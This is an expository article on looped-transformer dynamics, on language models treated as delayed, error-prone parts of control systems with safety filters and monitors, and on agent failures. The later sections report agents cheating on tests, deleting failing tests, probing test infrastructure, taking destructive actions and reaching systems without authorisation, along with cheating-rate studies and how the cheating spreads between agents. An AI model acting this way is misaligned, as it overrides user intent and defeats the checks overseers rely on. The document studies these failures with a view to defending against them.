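*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) analyses the derivative of the update at a fixed point. If its largest eigenvalue is below 1 in magnitude, nearby states converge. But if the input enters only as the starting state, the loop loses information about the question as it converges. If an eigenvalue is above 1 in magnitude, the loop practically never reaches the fixed point. Designers can avoid this conflict by adding the input again on every pass, as in the model described in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026). The fixed point can then depend on the question even though the starting state no longer affects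 the result.

*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* reports that the states of looped language models tend to approach fixed points. It counts a token in the looped model Huginn as converged once its hidden state changes by less than 2% per pass and stays below that threshold for the rest of the experiment. Tokens converged after different numbers of passes, and later tokens sometimes converged before earlier ones. The correlation between a token's position and the number of passes it needed was only 0.14. The 2% threshold is a practical test and doesn't prove convergence, since many small changes in the same direction can add up to a large one.

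Some looped models do not converge to a fixed point. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) reports one with 96 million parameters and a largest Lyapunov exponent of 0.196, at which small differences double about every 3.5 passes. Its validation loss was 5.67, close to the 5.58 of GPT-2, an ordinary transformer with 124 million parameters. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a trained model that gives useful answers before it reaches a fixed point. Convergence is therefore not a good proxy for performance in these models.

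### Chaos when the feedback is continuous

Jones studied a simpler loop than ordinary generation. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Jones averaged the embeddings of all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and fed this average back in instead of picking one token. The prompt stayed fixed and each average replaced the last, so the text did not grow. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the state was a list of 896 numbers.

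Without the transformer, and with the same embeddings for input and output, this loop becomes the modern Hopfield update, which has the embeddings as its stored patterns and cannot cycle. Jones studied the loop with the transformer included, in fifteen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and found both cycles and chaos in three model families.

The derivative of the loop helps explain when chaos can occur. It is the product of 1/T, the covariance of the embeddings under the model's probabilities, and the derivative of the transformer. Here T is the temperature, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. The factor 1/T is small at high temperatures, and the covariance almost vanishes at low ones because one token usually takes nearly all the probability. In four long series of runs, chaos appeared only at temperatures between about 0.6 and 1.9.

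Contraction can be proved at high temperatures, but the proof is of little practical use. Jones estimates that it requires a temperature of at least 2,700, more than 1,000 times the highest temperature at which these runs were chaotic.

Proofs about particular cycles were more successful. Jones used interval arithmetic, which guarantees bounds on rounding errors, to prove that the full transformer map has an attracting eight-step cycle at one setting. At another setting, cycles of two and three steps both attract nearby states. These are local certificates for a real language model, but only for the simplified loop.

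The measurements also show that a finite run can look chaotic when a longer one would settle into a cycle. In one region of temperatures and other settings, 30% of the settings looked chaotic after a few hundred steps. Jones followed 192 of these for 100,000 steps, and 49 settled into cycles.

Chaos also made the output hard to reproduce. Jones ran loops twice, changing only how the computer grouped them into batches, which slightly alters the rounding. The text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but in only 7 of 192 periodic ones.

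### When two runs of the same model separate

Language models ordinarily generate text by picking discrete tokens, so a small internal difference can have no visible effect until it suddenly changes which token is picked. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) slightly changed the embeddings of a prompt and compared the resulting runs of a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model always picked the most probable token, so the differences between runs did not come from random sampling.

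At first, both runs in a pair produced the same tokens. The distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank, which gave a negative exponent. Then one token differed and became part of all later inputs, and the runs quickly separated. About 90% of pairs followed this pattern. An engineer who stopped measuring before the tokens differed would have concluded that the runs were converging.

Because of these jumps, an exponential curve fitted the distances poorly, and Jaca and colleagues preferred to count the tokens until the two runs first differed. That count depended on the limit set on how much earlier text the model could use. At some intermediate limits, the changed prompt dropped out of range while both runs still had the same tokens, so they never separated. Jaca and colleagues compare language models to delay systems because a stretch of past text determines what comes next.

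They describe the behaviour as chaotic, but the term needs care. If the model uses only a fixed number of recent tokens and always picks the most probable next one, it has finitely many possible inputs, so the text must eventually repeat, even if that takes far longer than any experiment.

Models sometimes also start repeating themselves early, producing the same phrase in a loop. Farid measured how GPT-2 and Pythia leave such loops when tokens are sampled at random. The chance of leaving at each token is roughly e^(−gap/T), where the gap is the difference between the repeated token's score and that of its best competitor, and T is the sampling temperature. With a gap of 5, the model leaves about once in 150 tokens at T = 1, but only about once in 22,000 at T = 0.5.

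Whether a loop counts as a trap depends on how long the run lasts. Farid found that the gap grows as the repetition continues and then levels off. Programs that adjusted the temperature or went back to the start of the loop removed exact repetition, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature.

### Repeated paraphrase and translation

Other experiments give a model's complete answer back to it with the same instruction. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to paraphrase 1,000 English sentences, then to paraphrase the results, for 15 rounds. They measured the edit distance, the share of characters that must be changed to turn one text into another.

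The texts tended to alternate between two groups of similar wordings. To measure this, Wang and colleagues took the average edit distance between each text and the one two rounds earlier, and subtracted it from 1. The score was 0.60 for Llama-3-70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A text that never changed would score 1 without alternating, but comparisons of all pairs of rounds showed that neighbouring texts differed more than texts two rounds apart.

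The cycles were approximate, and the experiment favoured them. At each round, Wang and colleagues generated ten candidates and kept the most probable one. Choosing a candidate at random weakened the pattern. Switching between models or between simple prompts did not remove it, and other changes had mixed effects in tests on paragraphs:

| Change to the loop | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
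| Replace words with synonyms in 5% of the text | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Insert or delete words in 5% of the text | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Swap words in 5% of the text | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Ask for more varied grammar and wording | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Even at a score of 0.67, the text partly returned to earlier wording. That score corresponds to an edit distance of 0.33 over two rounds, whereas a single direct paraphrase changed the text by 0.68.

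Translating back and forth between two languages scored 0.87, but this is weaker evidence of a cycle in the model's behaviour because the task itself alternates between languages. The score does show that the text changed little over each round trip.

*Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) compares meanings instead of characters. A separate program turned each text into an embedding, and Tacheny adjusted the similarity between embeddings to match human judgements. An 8-billion-parameter model started from one sentence about music and rewrote it 50 times. When the instruction was to make the sentence more fluent, each version's similarity to the previous one was between 0.82 and 0.95. Similarity to the original levelled off near 0.75, so the meaning drifted somewhat and then stayed in one area.

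When the instruction was to summarise the sentence and negate its main idea, consecutive similarities mostly ranged from 0.2 to 0.6. Tacheny found no clusters and concluded that the loop wandered without settling. But the method counts texts as a cluster only if consecutive ones are similar, so a loop that alternated perfectly between a statement and its opposite would also show no clusters. One starting sentence is too little evidence for the broader claim that the prompt determines whether a loop settles.

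### What counts as the state, and which distance

The two paraphrase results can both be true of the same loop. If a model alternates between "in this way" and "in this manner", the characters change every round while the meaning stays the same. The loop therefore cycles when measured by edit distance, but has settled when measured by a distance based on meaning.

When the state is a fixed-length list of numbers, the sign of the Lyapunov exponent doesn't depend on the choice of norm. Any two norms differ by at most a constant factor, whose effect vanishes when the logarithm is divided by a large number of steps n. With distances between texts, the sign can depend on the choice, because a distance may give little or no weight to differences that affect what happens next. For example, adding "not" to an instruction is a small edit that reverses its meaning.

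Hidden states are not necessarily a better basis for comparison. *Lost in State Space* (2026) compared representations of unrelated sentences from a Mamba model with 130 million parameters and found an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. With representations this similar, an experimenter who treated 0.99 as agreement would conclude that nearly every pair of runs had converged. The choice of threshold also affected the result for Tacheny's fluent rewriting loop, where the number of clusters fell from five to two to one as the allowed spread increased.

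The choice of state matters as much. In the simple paraphrase loop, only the latest text passes to the next round, so that text is the state, apart from random sampling. When Wang and colleagues also gave the model the previous text and asked for something different from both, the loop moved to a three-step cycle. The state then included both texts, much as the state of a delayed network includes its past values.

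In ordinary generation, the state is the whole text so far, which grows with every token and so never returns to an earlier value. Researchers use "cycle" here to mean that the recent tokens repeat. The text and the weights determine the hidden activations, except for rounding, which can depend on how a server groups its requests.

An agent's state also includes its memory files and the parts of the outside world that its actions can change. Two agents with identical conversations can act differently if someone has edited a file that only one of them reads. An agent's text can also settle while the system as a whole keeps changing. For example, the agent may report "waiting" at every step while a log file grows until the disk is full.

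### From text loops to agent runs

None of these text experiments includes tools, memory files or a changing environment, so their numbers don't apply directly to agents. Divergence between runs is also different from error, because two agents can take different actions and both finish the task, and an agent can repeat the same mistake in every run.

How errors build up depends on how often an agent corrects its mistakes as well as how often it makes them. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step. If it never corrects its mistakes, about 63% of runs contain one after 100 steps. If it has a 20% chance per step of correcting an existing mistake, fewer than 5% of runs contain an uncorrected mistake at any given step.

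This calculation assumes constant rates, as the basic model of Markovian jumps does. That assumption may not hold, since Farid's repetition loops became harder to leave the longer they lasted. If an agent's mistakes behave the same way, correction rates measured just after a mistake will make long runs look safer than they are.

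## Language models treated as delayed, unreliable parts of a control system

Engineers may be able to prove properties of a machine that a language model influences, even if they cannot predict what the model will write. Usually, they leave a fast, conventional controller in charge of the machine and let the model change only that controller's targets or settings. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey such systems and argue that existing control theory fits them. A language model responds late, and sometimes wrongly or not at all, and engineers have analysed communication links with similar faults for decades.

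### A slow supervisor over a fast controller

Du and Chan's model has two loops. The fast loop computes the command u from the machine's state x every few milliseconds. The slow loop calls the language model every few seconds or minutes for a list of settings θ:

θ(tₖ) = Λ(D(tₖ), c(tₖ))

u(t) = κ(x(t); θ(tₖ)) until the next answer arrives.

Λ stands for the language model, D for measurements and logs, c for context such as goals in plain language, and κ for the fast controller's rule. LanguageMPC, a driving system in the survey, works in roughly this way, using a language model's decisions to adjust the settings of a conventional motion planner.

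The model's answer may differ from the ideal settings θ* by an error δ:

θ = θ* + δ, with P(‖δ‖ > ε) ≤ β(ε).

The function β limits how often the error exceeds ε. If the command changes by at most L for each unit of change in the settings, the error shifts the command by at most L‖δ‖. This shift acts on the fast loop as an ordinary disturbance, the kind that input-to-state stability (ISS) describes.

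Du and Chan turn this into a template. If the loop with ideal settings is ISS and the error satisfies the tail bound, the state should end up within a limit that grows with the size of the error and the time between calls. They call this "a design template, not a theorem", because each system needs its own proof that the assumptions hold. Their mapping also covers the model's other faults:

| Feature of the language model | Treated as | Existing tool |
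|---|---|---|
| Response time | Signal delay | Lyapunov–Krasovskii functionals |
| Failed or timed-out call | Lost packet, after which the controller keeps its last settings | Random or Markovian models of loss |
| Output made of tokens | Quantisation, or rounding to a fixed set of values | Quantised control |
| Wrong answer | Bounded disturbance | ISS |
| Irregular calls | Sampling triggered by events | Event-triggered control |

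### A bound for a greenhouse

Suppose a language model sets the target temperature of a greenhouse. A heater controller moves the temperature x toward the current target θ according to x′ = −0.5(x − θ), with time in minutes. The ideal target θ* depends on the weather and the crop, and changes by at most 0.1 °C per minute. The model receives a request every 5 minutes, takes half a minute to answer, and is never wrong by more than 1 °C. The controller rounds each answer to the nearest half degree.

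Let e = x − θ* be the distance from the ideal. Then

e′ = −0.5e + 0.5(θ − θ*) − θ*′.

In the long run, |e| is at most the largest value of |θ − θ*| plus 0.1/0.5. An answer is half a minute old when it arrives and stays in use for another 5 minutes, so the target can be up to 5.5 minutes out of date.

| Source of error | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Assumed limit | 1.00 °C |
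| Rounding | Half of 0.5 | 0.25 °C |
| Old data | 0.1 × 5.5 | 0.55 °C |
| Slow heater | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.20 °C |
| Total | | 2.00 °C |

The template works for this greenhouse. Each additional consecutive failed call adds 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 °C to the bound, while a model that answered instantly would reduce it by only 0.05 °C, so reducing consecutive failures is more worthwhile than reducing the delay.

The example is easy because the ideal target does not depend on the greenhouse's own temperature. Suppose instead the model reads the temperature error z at each call and moves the target by 1.2 times that error in the opposite direction. If the heater settles between calls and the reading is fresh, z(k+1) = −0.2z(k), and the error soon vanishes. If the reading is one call old, z(k+1) = z(k) − 1.2z(k−1), and the error oscillates and grows by about 10% per call. The theorems on delayed feedback cover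 this case, but they require a limit on how strongly the model reacts. Du and Chan acknowledge that language models lack the boundedness and continuity that such analyses rely on.

The template also needs care when the model sets a gain instead of a target. For the plant x′ = x + u with u = −θx, an ideal gain of θ = 3 gives x′ = −2x. An error δ in the gain changes the command by δx, which grows with the state, so no single L works for all states. If the model returns 0.5 instead of 3, the state grows as x′ = 0.5x until the next answer. An engineer can avoid this by proving the fast loop stable for every gain the model may select. With several state variables, slow calls also help, because the gap between them acts as a dwell time.

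### Rare errors over many calls

The greenhouse bound assumes that the model is never wrong by more than 1 °C, but Du and Chan's tail bound allows rare exceptions. Suppose that an error exceeds the limit once in 10,000 independent calls. The chance of at least one such error in 10,000 calls is

1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%.

At one call every 5 minutes, 10,000 calls take about five weeks. A single bad target matters in this greenhouse because the temperature moves 92% of the way to that target in 5 minutes.

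Reducing the five-week risk to 1% requires an error rate of about one in a million. Showing that rate with 95% confidence takes about 3 million independent test calls with no large errors. The tests must also resemble real use, and someone must know the right answer to each.

Du and Chan consider conformal prediction the most direct way to get such bounds. This statistical method uses past errors to set a range that should contain the next result with a chosen frequency, if the future resembles the past. With n past errors, it cannot support an error rate below 1/(n + 1), so a rate of one in 10,000 needs at least 9,999 past calls with known answers. *Learning to Probe LLM-Generated Controllers Online with Conformally Regularized Data Sampling* (2026) shows how much work collecting them can take. It uses a language model to choose the weights in a predictive controller's objective function,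 and learns to predict how well the resulting controller will perform. Each data point requires a call to the model, an optimisation and a complete run of the controlled system.

The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that errors are more likely after earlier errors. In one set of repeated runs, with the model and task held fixed, a tool call that left the usual path raised the chance of a deviation at the next call by 22.7 percentage points. In another, GPT-4's attempts to edit code eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. This drop may partly reflect harder tasks.

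One cause is that a model reads its own earlier mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a 12-billion-parameter model sustained a task for longer when its context included fewer of its past turns. Asking models to check their own work did not fully remove the effect. Shortening the history works only for tasks that do not depend on older information.

Clustering makes errors start less often and last longer. Suppose errors still affect one call in 10,000 on average but arrive in runs of 100. The chance of any error in five weeks falls to about 1%, but each run lasts more than 8 hours. Although the 63% figure overstates how often clustered errors start, it is therefore not a worst case for harm.

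Consulting a second model may help less than expected, because models often choose the same wrong answer. If two models each failed once in 10,000 calls and their failures were independent, both would fail on the same call once in 100 million. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that failures are not independent. On one set of questions, a Google model and a model from the company Writer were both wrong about 22% of the time, and they gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of those cases. More accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors.

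### Late answers and failed calls

A language model's response time has no natural upper limit, but an engineer can impose one with a timeout, which turns every late answer into a failed call. It then helps to know how many calls can fail in a row.

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) measured commercial services that run open-weight models. In late 2025, the share of slow responses was below 0.3% at some providers and close to 5% at others, although the paper does not give its threshold for "slow". If 5% of calls failed independently, twelve failures in a row would practically never happen. But a one-hour outage would cause twelve in a row in the greenhouse and raise the error bound from 2 °C to 8 °C.

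Outages in AI services can have shared causes. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied 156 serious incidents over three months in Microsoft's systems for running AI models. About 60% began in the software that runs the models, and about 40% of those were timeouts. Exhausted resources were among the causes. A mathematical model of failed calls therefore needs an outage mode. The chance of leaving that mode may depend on how long the outage has lasted, which an ordinary Markov model does not allow.

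Failures also depend on load. Li and colleagues found that requests were fewest between 6 and 8 a.m. and peaked between 3 and 4 p.m. A stability proof can sometimes allow for these changes if the failure and repair rates stay within known limits. The problem is harder when the controlled machine affects the rates. Response time depends partly on the length of the input and output, and a machine with a fault may produce many alarms for the model to process, so answers could be slowest when they are most needed.

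Some failures are also hard to recognise. Li and colleagues found services that reported success but returned an empty reply or one containing an error message. A controller keeps its last settings after a failed call only if its software detects the failure. If the software reads an empty reply as zero, the failure produces a wrong command instead of being handled as a lost packet.

### Wrong digits and wrong goals

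Rounding 21.3 °C to 21.5 °C is ordinary quantisation, with an error of at most half a step. A model that writes numbers as text can also swap two digits or drop a decimal point, turning 21.5 into 215, so outputs that look similar can have different effects. Words such as "open" and "close" have no values between them. Du and Chan raise the same difficulty for groups of agents that exchange messages, asking "what is the quantization error of a sentence?"

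Treating a wrong answer as a bounded disturbance fails most clearly when the model picks the wrong goal. Suppose a language model sends a hospital robot to deliver medicine to room 12 instead of room 21. The robot's position error never exceeds the size of the building, its motors remain stable and it hits nothing. None of this limits the harm of giving the medicine to the wrong patient.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses part of this gap. Vehicle safety checks usually look for collisions and manoeuvres the vehicle cannot perform. The paper's framework also checks whether a high-level command leaves the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. Someone still has to state the mission correctly, because a wrong destination can pass all of these checks.

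Du and Chan acknowledge that a language model's error is "not yet a bounded disturbance". Models can assign high probability to wrong answers, so one cannot infer how often they err from their output probabilities. The survey also reports almost no Lyapunov or ISS analyses of systems with a language model in the loop.

An engineer can limit the error in a numerical setting by rejecting answers outside a fixed range. If the greenhouse accepts only targets between 15 and 25 °C, and the ideal target is also in that range, the error can never exceed 10 °C. If the crop survives every temperature in the range, the engineer doesn't need to estimate how often the model errs.

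### Control barrier functions and fallback controllers

The range of acceptable commands for a moving machine depends on its current state. A control barrier function expresses this dependence. It is a function h of the state that is at least zero where the machine is safe. The controller must never let h fall faster than a set multiple of its current value.

Consider a robot at distance x from a wall that approaches at speed u, so that x′ = −u. To keep it at least 0.1 m away, let h = x − 0.1 and require h′ ≥ −2h. This means that

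u ≤ 2(x − 0.1).

The argument used for the single neuron gives h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−2t), so a robot that starts outside the 0.1 m limit never crosses it. If a language model outputs a command of 0.5 m/s, the robot moves at that speed until it is 0.35 m from the wall and then slows down. This kind of safety filter replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. With several state variables, it usually solves a small optimisation problem at every step. A heavy robot cannot change speed instantly, so its barrier function must also allow for braking distance.

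An alternative is to switch controllers completely. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes the Simplex architecture, which pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. A monitor switches to the simple controller when the system approaches an unsafe region.

The plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) illustrates when the handover must happen. The controller u = −1.5 tanh(x) returns every state with |x| ≤ 6 to the origin, as proved earlier with a Lyapunov function. If commands are limited to |u| ≤ 1.5 and |x| ≤ 3.75, the unverified controller can issue any command for one step, because the next state will be at most 1.2 × 3.75 + 1.5 = 6 in size. Farther out, the monitor must check each command before the plant receives it. If the monitor can intervene only every second step, the unrestricted range halves to |x| ≤ 1.875.

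*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) compares these methods. Barrier filters can make a command switch rapidly back and forth, and both these filters and reachable-set checks add computing time. The paper favours Simplex for devices with little computing power.

All these methods depend on a correct reading of the state. If the robot's sensor adds 0.15 m to every distance, the filter stops the robot only at x = −0.05, behind the wall's surface. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a filter can fail along with the planner if both use the same corrupted camera images or map. An independent distance sensor may then improve safety more than a better language model.

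### Systems that engineers proved safe or tested

*Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete proof. GPT-4o received a robot's position, distance readings and target, and proposed a plan of the next few speeds and turning rates. A safety layer used 600 recorded steps of the robot's motion to compute the positions it could reach under the plan. If any of these positions overlapped an obstacle, the layer adjusted the plan. If the adjustment failed, the robot continued with its previous safe plan, which ended in a stop.

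The proof is by induction. A robot that starts at rest in a safe place can stay there, and at each later step either the new plan passes the check or the old safe plan is still available. The theorem assumes that obstacles do not move, that the robot senses all of them immediately, that disturbances stay within known limits, and that the robot can brake to a stop within a fixed number of steps. It also needs a valid upper bound on how sharply the robot's motion can vary with its state and commands, which Hafez and colleagues estimate from the recorded data.

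The robot needs a separate safety layer because it can move too far between the language model's answers. A token quota limited GPT-4o to about 1.5 answers per second, so at its top speed of 0.5 m/s the robot could travel 33 cm between answers, while the system let it pass within 10 cm of obstacles. The safety calculation took 0.04 to 0.22 seconds, depending on the number of obstacles and the length of the plan. The simulated robot did not collide in any of the six combinations tested, and a small real vehicle also reached its target without hitting the obstacles.

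The theorem guarantees that the robot stays safe, but not that it reaches its goal. The wording of the prompt affected the robot's performance, and some prompts led to no successful plan. The result also qualifies Du and Chan's claim that guarantees weaken as a language model gets closer to the fast loop. Here the model chooses speeds directly, but the safety guarantee still holds because it comes from the filter.

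Drone displays show how often such a filter may have to correct a language model's plans. *Swarm-GPT* (2023) used a language model to turn music into flight paths. In 97 simulated trials, only 21 of the model's original plans were free of collisions, which included drones flying close enough to disturb one another's air. For the later version, *SwarmGPT*, Schuck, Dahanaggamaarachchi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 combine ready-made movements such as waves and spirals. Each drone then solves its own optimisation problem to keep its distance from its neighbours' predicted paths and stay within limits on speed and thrust. The researchers tested the system with up to 200 simulated and 20 real drones.

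A formula labelled as a Lyapunov analysis can also prove very little. In *LLMs-guided adaptive compensator*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to design a correction for an existing robot controller. In tests on a soft robot arm and a humanoid, the correction outperformed several conventional adaptive controllers. Their stability analysis uses V = ½(e₁² + e₂²), where e₁ is the position error and e₂ the velocity error. Without the correction's integral term, V falls when e₂ > 0 and 1.02e₁ + e₂ > 15, or when both inequalities are reversed.

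Zhou and colleagues call this "regionally asymptotic stability", but their inequality does not cover small errors, which an asymptotically stable system must recover from. It does not bound large errors either, because it leaves out states where e₁ is large and negative while e₂ is positive. The analysis also sets one coefficient of the plant to 1, although their model lets it range from 0 to 4. The experiments are therefore better evidence for this controller than the analysis is.

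### Acting without a plant equation

The methods above need a way to predict what a command will do. Robots and drones have equations of motion, or at least recorded motion with known error limits. An agent that edits software, manages accounts or writes to people acts on a system with no comparable equation.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, try to learn a substitute. They represent the agent's state z by a text history of what it has observed and done. A margin ℓ measures how far the world is from failure, for example how far a bank balance is above the user's monthly living costs. The value of a state is

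V(z) = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ).

If V is at least zero, some way of acting avoids failure. The guardrail allows an action if the estimated value after it is positive, and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the highest value. Pandya and colleagues stress that refusing to act can be unsafe, since a car that stops steering near an obstacle may crash.

They learned V and the fallback actions by reinforcement learning in three simulated settings: driving, online commerce and advice to a driver. Their guardrails detected danger more accurately than guardrails that classify text, without reducing task performance. But the learned V is an estimate that no verifier has checked at every state. Their equation also averages over what may happen next, so a positive value does not guarantee that every run stays safe. Training also needs a simulator that measures the true margin,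 so the method still depends on a model of the system.

Failed calls are harder to handle when the agent's actions go through a network. In Du and Chan's model, a lost answer leaves the settings unchanged, but if an agent sends a payment and receives no reply, the payment may have gone through anyway. Wang and colleagues report a benchmark in which leading models repeated an action that was already under way or had been redelivered in 56–74% of episodes. In another benchmark, simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. Attaching a unique key to every request, so that the receiving service could recognise repeats, lowered the rate of duplicates from 28% to 4% in the first benchmark. This fix comes from database and payment-system design and doesn't require stability theory.

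A fallback controller is also hard to find. A robot can brake, but some of an agent's actions cannot be undone, such as sending an email that someone has since read. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. According to its annotations, returning the agent to its state just before the original error would have been enough to recover in 35 of them. *ADMITBench* (2026), a test of language models that advise industrial operators, borrows the separation between an untrusted adviser and an independent checker from verified runtime protection, but states that it does not inherit the formal guarantees.

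A barrier still works for the parts of software that have exact rules. Suppose an account holds B and must never fall below b. If the bank refuses every payment larger than B − b, no sequence of requests from the agent can take the balance below b. The bank must process payments one at a time, because two simultaneous requests could otherwise both pass the check against the same balance. The proof needs no assumption about the language model, but it covers only the balance, so the agent could still send every permitted payment to the wrong person.

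## Agent failures and the properties a stability proof leaves out

A minimum bank balance is easy to protect because a number defines the forbidden states. Some of the agent failures recorded by developers, testers and users are also defined by a number, but many are not.

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 complaints about agents from public posts. A language model sorted the complaints into categories, often assigning several to the same complaint. About 43% describe an agent that did more than the user wanted, 17% a destructive action, 7% unauthorised access and 6% cheating on a task. The worst 3.4% involved irreversible or critical harm, while 41% involved no real damage. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many runs went well, so the figures do not show how often agents fail.

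For the purpose of asking what a proof could have prevented, the failures sort as follows:

| Failure | Example | What a proof could exclude | What the proof needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway loop | An agent repeats an action until the disk is full | Running past a fixed budget | A counter the agent cannot change |
| Error cascade | Agents copy a cheat from one another | Unlimited spread | An upper limit on how often agents copy |
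| Cheating on a task | An agent passes the check without doing the work | Cheats that use a blocked action | A definition of honest success, or a list of cheats |
| Leaving the permitted environment | An agent reaches another company's computers | Every route in the model | A complete model of connections and permissions |
| Harm through a legitimate tool | An agent deletes a file that colleagues need | Deletion of protected files | A record of which files matter |

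### Loops and cascades

Runaway loops are the easiest case. Let V be the number of steps left in an agent's budget. A program outside the agent lowers V by 1 at each step and halts the agent when V reaches zero. V works like a Lyapunov function: because it falls at every step, the run must end, whatever the model writes. If the agent can start copies of itself, the copies must share its remaining budget, because if every copy gets a fresh 100 steps, the group may never stop. The proof doesn't show that the agent finishes its work, and halting it after it debits one bank account but before it credits the other can do damage.

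Cascades are harder to analyse because the proof needs a number that depends on how models behave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

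Because of that 2%, a fully honest network is not an equilibrium. The useful question is whether a small supply of new cheats leads to only a small number of cheaters, which is the idea behind input-to-state stability (ISS). Suppose each neighbour copies a cheat with probability 0.44. In a ring, where every agent has two neighbours, one new cheat leads to about 2.6 cheaters on average, so 2% grows to about 5%. If every agent has four neighbours and the network has few short loops, each copied cheat reaches three new agents and produces 1.32 further copies on average. Cheating then tends to spread until it runs out of honest agents.

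An engineer could use this kind of calculation to decide how many agents may read one another's work, but the result is rough. Vaid's 44% includes agents with several cheating neighbours, so the chance per neighbour may be lower, though it may be higher on another task. A proof needs an upper limit on this chance that holds in actual use, and an experiment can only estimate that limit.

### What Gray Swan measured

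The security company Gray Swan launched a public comparison of cheating rates in December 2026. The comparison, in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, covers 20 models and defines the cheating rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios use 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

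| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the highest and lowest cheating rates is far too large to be chance, but small differences mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average also doesn't show where the cheating happens. A model that cheats every time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others scores 4%, and so does a model that cheats once in 25 runs of every scenario. An engineer could fix the first model by blocking one action, but that wouldn't fix the second.

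Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, which also makes the results hard for outsiders to check. According to Faisal, the company pays for its public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, chaired OpenAI's safety committee in 2024, as Peters reported in *The Verge*. These facts make it more valuable for an independent group to repeat the tests, though they are not evidence of bias.

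Someone also has to decide which runs count as cheating. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) warns that human inspectors and language-model judges can both be unreliable, and instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses them. The program detects use of the planted loopholes reliably, but an agent may find others. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to look for cheating in its own tests and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

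Cheating rates also vary widely between tasks. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites an evaluation in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one test. Even an agent that cheats at a rate of 0.8% has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent tasks.

Instructions make such failures less frequent but do not rule them out. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the strictest prompt, which included a list of forbidden behaviour and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more. Some of the cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure. A prompt changes only how likely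 an action is, so a measured drop in frequency cannot replace a reachable-set proof about which states are possible.

### Converging to the wrong result

Stability can make cheating more persistent. Suppose a program has b bugs, each of which makes one test fail, and an agent works until the number of failing tests, f, is zero. It can repair a bug in ten minutes, which lowers both b and f by 1, or delete a failing test in one minute, which lowers only f. The agent always takes the quicker option, so it deletes tests until f is zero and leaves b unchanged.

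Let V = f. V is zero at the agent's goal and falls by 1 every minute until the agent gets there, so the agent reaches the goal from every starting point. If the program starts with five bugs, the agent has deleted every failing test after five minutes. The remaining tests all pass, but the program still has five bugs. If an engineer restores a test, the agent deletes it again, so the system returns to its equilibrium after every disturbance, as stability requires.

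Trying to prove convergence with V = b, where b is the number of bugs, would expose the problem because b never falls. But this requires counting the bugs, and an engineer who could do that would have little need for the tests. A simpler remedy is to deny the agent permission to change test files. A proof can then rule out the deletion of tests, but the agent might still write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers.

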